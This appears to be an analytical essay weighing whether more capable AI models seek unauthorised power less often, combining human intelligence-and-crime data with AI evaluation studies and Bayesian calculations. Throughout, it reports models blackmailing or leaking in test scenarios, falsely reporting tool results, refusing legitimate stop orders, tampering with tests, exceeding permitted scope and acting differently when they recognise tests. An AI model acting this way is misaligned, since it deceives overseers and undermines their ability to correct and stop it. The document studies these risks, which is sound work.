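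The audit by Wang and colleagues shows how easily such figures change when more models are included. The researchers placed models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets, and scored how often they avoided doing so. A negative correlation between capability and this score means that more capable models tended to behave worse. Across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the rank correlation (which compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores) was −0.44. The researchers then added 19 models. Among these alone, the correlation was +0.07, and among all 40 it was −0.16.

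They also measured how well models resisted "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around safety training. The intervals in the table use the formula above and treat the models as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

| Good conduct measured | Models | Correlation with capability | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group result when helping is free | 8 | 0.16 | −0.61 to 0.78 |
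| Avoiding forbidden tools | 12 | 0.10 | −0.50 to 0.64 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks, first sample | 21 | −0.44 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks, larger sample | 40 | −0.16 | −0.45 to 0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, first sample | 21 | 0.08 | −0.36 to 0.49 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, larger sample | 41 | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.59 |

The change from −0.44 to −0.16 could be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.25 to 0.78. The change doesn't show that newer models have become safer as they have become more capable. In a similar case, Wang and colleagues found that two safety benchmarks seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

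The sign of the relationship can also depend on the task. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models for deception, such as claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file did not exist. Each task had a neutral version and one with an added inducement, such as a reward or a gap in supervision. The scores are rates of deception, so higher is worse.

| Type of task | Average deception, neutral | Average deception, with inducement | More capable models, with inducement |
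|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting results | 10% | 51% | Generally deceived less |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% | Deceived slightly more |
| Long projects | 31% | 87% | Too close to 100% to tell |

The Claude models show this reversal. When given an inducement, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest and oldest of the three, deceived in 67% of tool tasks and 28% of coding tasks. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 36% of tool tasks and 64% of coding tasks. A study that used only tool tasks would have found Opus 5 much more honest than Haiku 4.5, and a study that used only coding tasks would have found the opposite.

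Obvious temptations sometimes led to less deception than subtle ones. When Xu and colleagues gave Opus 5 one inducement in tool tasks, it deceived 59% of the time. When they combined four, it deceived 19% of the time, and its refusal rate rose from 24% to 57%. The researchers think combining inducements made the manipulation easier to notice. If so, a capable model may do well on crude tests of honesty and worse in ordinary work.

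### Power-seeking during routine work

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for power-seeking directly. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and counted cases where a model acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted shutdown beyond what its tasks required. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those. The corrected power-seeking rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

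Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for about 22 of the 40 cases, and some of these look more like confusion than ambition. The model had access to a list of upcoming tasks and sometimes started one before anyone had assigned it, guessing from the task's name what it involved. The table shows five of the other models.

| Model | Tasks completed, depending on instructions | Power-seeking | Approximate cases in 400 tasks |
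|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% to 81% | 1.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% to 75% | 1.5% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% to 44% | 0.8% | 3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31% to 43% | 0.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% to 38% | 0.3% | 1 |

The models that completed more tasks tended to seek power more often, with a rank correlation of 0.8. But with only five models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 13% of the time, and one or two more cases could change the order. Task completion is also a doubtful measure of ability here, because the GPT models sometimes passed by tampering with the tests.

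Persistence may explain part of the pattern. Models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0% of tasks that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on a hard task after four or five steps, so it had fewer chances to do anything improper. A persistent agent is more useful, but it also spends more time in situations where the permitted methods have failed.

These low rates exclude resistance to orders to stop, which many people would count as power-seeking. The researchers scored it separately, and including it would have changed the results substantially. During some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert, with an authorised code, telling it to stop. Although the order was legitimate, Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. These two models completed the most tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and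 Grok 4 Fast did not resist at all. Opus's stated reason was that the alert was probably an attack, because it arrived as an ordinary user message and an intruder could have copied the code. A careful human administrator might reason the same way.

*Instrumental Choices* gives better evidence about why models break rules. When the official procedure was available, the models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the procedure, that rose to 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was permitted, the models took it less often if the researchers had made it useless. The models therefore responded to whether the shortcut helped with the task, as instrumental convergence predicts, but most of them still did not take it when it was forbidden.

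### How training could set the sign

Training produces both a model's capability and its conduct, so it can improve both together or make them diverge. Liu and colleagues changed a model's conduct while leaving its capability roughly the same. They took Mistral-7B, a small model that cooperated less when it had a long memory, and trained it further on examples of reasoning about the future. When the model could see 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games, although the examples came from only one of them. Its scores on general benchmarks did not suffer. The researchers had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate.

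Reinforcement learning on tasks could have the opposite effect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues compared versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. In a run like this, the same training can increase both capability and reward-seeking.

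Grading could decide whether training makes a model more or less honest as it becomes more capable. Suppose a model tries to do what its user wants 99% of the time and whatever will earn a reward the other 1%. The first approach succeeds on 60% of training tasks and the second on 70%, because the grader misses some cheating. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the second approach by 70/60, that approach will account for about 4.5% of the model's behaviour after 10 rounds and about half after 30. If a better grader catches enough cheating to cut the second approach's success rate to 50%, each round multiplies its odds by 50/60 instead, and the model becomes more honest as it becomes more capable.

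The variety of training tasks could also matter. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) develops a mathematical theory of how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking. If there are 100 kinds of task, a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them, while a trick that works in only one is reinforced only when that task comes up. Varied training is also a common way to make a model generally capable, so it could be a source of both the general factor and reward-seeking.

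Developers then add safety training, which may reverse the effect in the situations it covers and leave it unchanged elsewhere. That could help explain why the effect is positive on some tests and negative on others.

### Differences from the human pattern

The link between intelligence and crime in humans is modest but runs in the same direction across countries and kinds of record, while the link between capability and conduct in AI models has no consistent direction. Wang and colleagues calculated separate correlations for each developer with at least four models. Some were positive and others negative, with averages of −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. After they adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the first measure and more than half in the second.

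These studies could easily have missed a weak relation. In Sweden, the correlation between ability and violent convictions was about −0.18. Detecting a relation of that size reliably would take about 240 independent models, several times as many as any of these studies had.

The human and AI data are also likely to err in different ways. Crime records probably understate offending by intelligent people, who are better at avoiding arrest. Tests that score the harm a model achieves make weak models look better behaved than they are, because these models fail at some of the harmful tasks they attempt. Capable models may also look better than they are if they recognise a test and behave well because of it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 of 1,680 runs. The model avoided the shortcut in ten of them, but in the other, a Gemini model suspected a test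 and took the shortcut anyway. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and its good behaviour would then not show what it would have done outside the test.

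## How much the human data should change an estimate

Evidence about people can inform an estimate about machines even when we are unsure that it applies to them. How much it should change the estimate depends on quantities nobody knows, but we can use rough numbers to see which of them matter. All the inputs in the calculations below are illustrative.

The hypothesis is that, under current training, greater capability makes agents seek unauthorised power less often, given the same opportunities. It is false if capability makes no difference or makes such power-seeking more common.

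### One calculation

Suppose a reader starts at even odds on the hypothesis and then learns that more intelligent people behave somewhat better. If the hypothesis is false, the reader would have given this pattern a probability of 0.3. If the hypothesis is true and the causes of the human pattern carry over to AI agents, the probability is 0.9, three times as high. If the causes don't carry over, the probability is 0.3 whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the odds stay even.

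Let t be the probability that the causes carry over. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, is

[0.9t + 0.3(1 − t)] / 0.3 = 3t + (1 − t)

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. At t = 0.1 the ratio is 1.2, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.2 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. At t = 0.5 the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to about 67%.

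| Starting probability | After the human data, t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 33% | 43% |
| 50% | 55% | 67% | 75% |
| 80% | 83% | 89% | 92% |

The starting probability has the largest effect on a reader's final estimate. Two people who start at 20% and 80% still disagree widely after seeing the same data, even if both are certain that the human causes carry over. But t has the largest effect on how far the data should move either person's estimate.

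Better studies of people can't make up for a low t. Suppose the human evidence were perfect, so that if the causes carried over, the pattern would be certain under a true hypothesis and impossible under a false one. At t = 0.1, the likelihood ratio would be (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3)/(0.9 × 0.3), or 1.37, and the probability of the hypothesis would reach only 58%. Raising t to 0.5 would increase that probability more, even with the evidence we already have.

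Physicists and philosophers have had a similar argument about black holes. Nobody can measure the faint radiation Stephen Hawking predicted they emit, so some physicists study laboratory systems that obey similar equations. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) uses a Bayesian model to show that such experiments can support a claim about black holes if some shared factor links the two systems. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) objects that this is circular, because it assumes the link. It compares this to observing thousands of humans to find out whether the population of China, taken as a whole, is conscious. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) argues that the assumption can be quite weak and still allow some support. Both points apply to the human data. Any t above zero lets the data count, but we can't find out what t is by studying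 more people.

### What would justify a higher or lower t

One way to estimate t is to list the possible causes of the human pattern and consider each separately. For simplicity, we assume for the numbers here that a single cause is responsible, though we are unsure which.

| Possible cause | Probability that it explains the human pattern | Probability that it would also restrain AI agents | Product |
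|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer lapses of self-control | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| More to lose by getting caught | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Decent attitudes learned along with other knowledge | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The products add up to a t of 0.26, which would move a reader from 50% to about 60%. A reader could defend a higher t if they think AI models absorb decent attitudes from human writing and clever people behave well for a similar reason. Someone who thinks clever people behave well mainly because they fear punishment should choose a lower t for any agent strong enough to escape it. Fewer lapses would mainly reduce accidental harm, so t could be higher for accidental harm than for deliberate power-seeking.

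Experiments on AI models could help settle the middle column of probabilities. Developers could give copies of a model different amounts of the same training, then offer each copy a chance to gain access it shouldn't have, with and without monitoring. If the more capable copies held back only when monitored, the risk of getting caught would be the likely cause. If they held back either way, learned attitudes would look more important. These results would also test the hypothesis directly, so the human data would add less. AI results half as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false would cancel the whole effect of the human data at t = 0.5. So far, the correlations across models have no consistent direction.

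The formula can also give the human data too much weight, because it assumes they are merely uninformative when the causes don't carry over. The same cause could have the opposite effect in an AI agent. Foresight, for example, might do so if the agent were much stronger than its partners. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the human causes carry over, a 0.2 chance that they work in reverse, and a 0.5 chance that the human data are uninformative. If a reversal makes the human pattern three times as likely when the hypothesis is false as when it is true, the likelihood ratio is 0.48/0.42, or 1.14. The probability rises to 53%, compared with 62% without the chance of a reversal.

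### Counting one cause several times

Supporters of the argument from clever people can point out that clever people cooperate more in repeated games, commit fewer crimes and have no greater taste for domination. If each finding doubled the odds, as the human pattern does at t = 0.5, the three together would raise a reader's estimate from 50% to 89%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if learning one finding doesn't help predict the others. But self-control probably helps people keep cooperating in a long game and stay out of court. A reader who has seen the crime data should therefore expect the result from the games, whatever is true of AI agents. Suppose the reader now gives it a probability of 0.80 if the hypothesis is true and 0.75 if it is false. The result from the games then multiplies the odds by 1.07 instead of 2, and the two findings together support a probability of 68% instead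 of 80%.

The data on manipulative traits should not raise the estimate at all. These traits have near-zero correlations with intelligence, which is what we would expect if ability had no effect on the wish for power, and in that case the hypothesis would be false.

Studies can also share a source of error. The Swedish studies of violence, charity and company leadership all use scores from the same military tests, so a flaw in those scores would affect all three. Evidence from a different country, with a different test and a different record of conduct, adds more than another result from the same registers.

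### Fewer violations and greater harm

The hypothesis is about how often agents seek power, and an agent can do so less often while becoming more dangerous. Suppose an agent breaks its limits 20 times in a million tasks, at an average cost of $1,000, for a total of $20,000. Its successor does so only 10 times in a million tasks, but it has access to more important systems, so each violation costs $10,000. The expected harm has risen fivefold, to $100,000. If users trust the new agent more and give it twice as many tasks, the expected harm is $200,000, ten times the original total.

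The rate would have to fall by 90% to cancel a tenfold increase in possible harm. Even the full difference in violent convictions across the Swedish ability bands would not be enough, since the estimate from brothers is a fivefold fall, or 80%.

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk so far. The model showed deception-related behaviour less than half as often as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but its rare reckless actions tended to have worse consequences. Anthropic compared it to a skilled mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs.

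Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) similarly assesses whether a model would attempt a harmful action separately from whether the attempt would succeed, since harm requires both. It rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

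Interpreting a rate also requires knowing the situations it was measured in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems in a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, most of which presumably offered no opportunity for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs of a British test of hacking skills with internet access.

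Measured rates are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) notes that an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of a test to one of its choices in 43% of transcripts. The blogger complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

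### How a review graded the direct evidence

If human data deserve only a small weight, the natural alternative is evidence from AI systems themselves, which also has serious gaps. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control. They made 25 assessments because some studies covered more than one property.

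Three of the researchers independently graded each study on construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure), content validity (whether it covers all the important parts) and external validity (whether the result would hold in real use). Each grade was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, a study needed at least two "reasonable" grades to make a property "highly" plausible or implausible. With fewer, it could make the property only "weakly" plausible or implausible.

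Of the 25 assessments, 16 came out as weakly plausible, 4 as weakly implausible, 4 as speculative and 1 as highly implausible. None earned a "reasonable" grade for external validity. The overall verdicts were:

| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a system is scored) | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
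| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits only the training situations) | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading it as a low probability. The verdicts also depend on the grader, since a strict one would call most of the properties speculative and a lenient one would call agency and strategic deception highly plausible.

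Agreement between studies is weaker evidence when they share a weakness. The two studies of self-preservation both found signs of it, but both used artificial crises that made the threat to the model or its goals very obvious. Role-playing could explain both results, so a third study with the same design would add little evidence.

The researchers stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so the review covers models more than a year old. Its conclusion about situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, looks out of date given the audit of Mythos 5.2. The review also focuses more on what models can do than on what they tend to do, and it doesn't compare more and less capable models. It therefore can't provide a starting probability for the hypothesis.

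The table applies Uuk and colleagues' criteria to the Swedish data on violent convictions. The criteria are detailed enough for this, although Uuk and colleagues did not grade any human studies themselves.

| Criterion | As evidence about violence among Swedish men | As evidence about power-seeking by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Caution, because convictions miss undetected crimes | Insufficient, because violence is not unauthorised power-seeking and IQ is not AI capability |
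| Content validity | Reasonable | Insufficient, because the data omit planned seizures of money or control |
| External validity | Reasonable, because they record real conduct in most of the male population | Insufficient, because they include no AI agents |

The same study would therefore rank above almost everything in the review as evidence about Swedish men, but at the bottom, as "speculative", as evidence about AI agents. The better human studies of games and leadership would have the same problem. A low grade of this kind justifies a small t, but not a t of zero. Uuk and colleagues note that their "speculative" label can hide evidence that points in a definite direction.

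### Errors to look for

Optimists often mistakenly forecast how machines will behave directly from a correlation in people, tacitly assuming that t is 1. If the human data are uninformative, a reader who started at 50% should stay there, but pessimists sometimes mistake a failure to carry over for evidence of danger.

Both sides can also change t to suit the finding. Someone who dismisses the crime data because AI agents aren't people should not rely on the experiment in which student leaders with more power took more from their followers. An optimist who accepts the crime data has to take that experiment seriously too, unless there is a specific reason to think that only one of the two causes carries over.

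A dramatic incident does not establish that an agent acts harmfully at a high rate, because the agent may have had many opportunities and taken few of them. Even if the rate falls, the risk may not, because the agent may have more opportunities or be able to do more harm with the ones it takes.

The hypothesis is about how the rate of power-seeking changes as agents become more capable, which is easy to confuse with how high the rate is. If the rate fell from 10% to 5%, the hypothesis would be true, but the agents would still be unsafe for most purposes. A rise from one in a trillion tasks to two in a trillion would make the hypothesis false, but the change might not matter.
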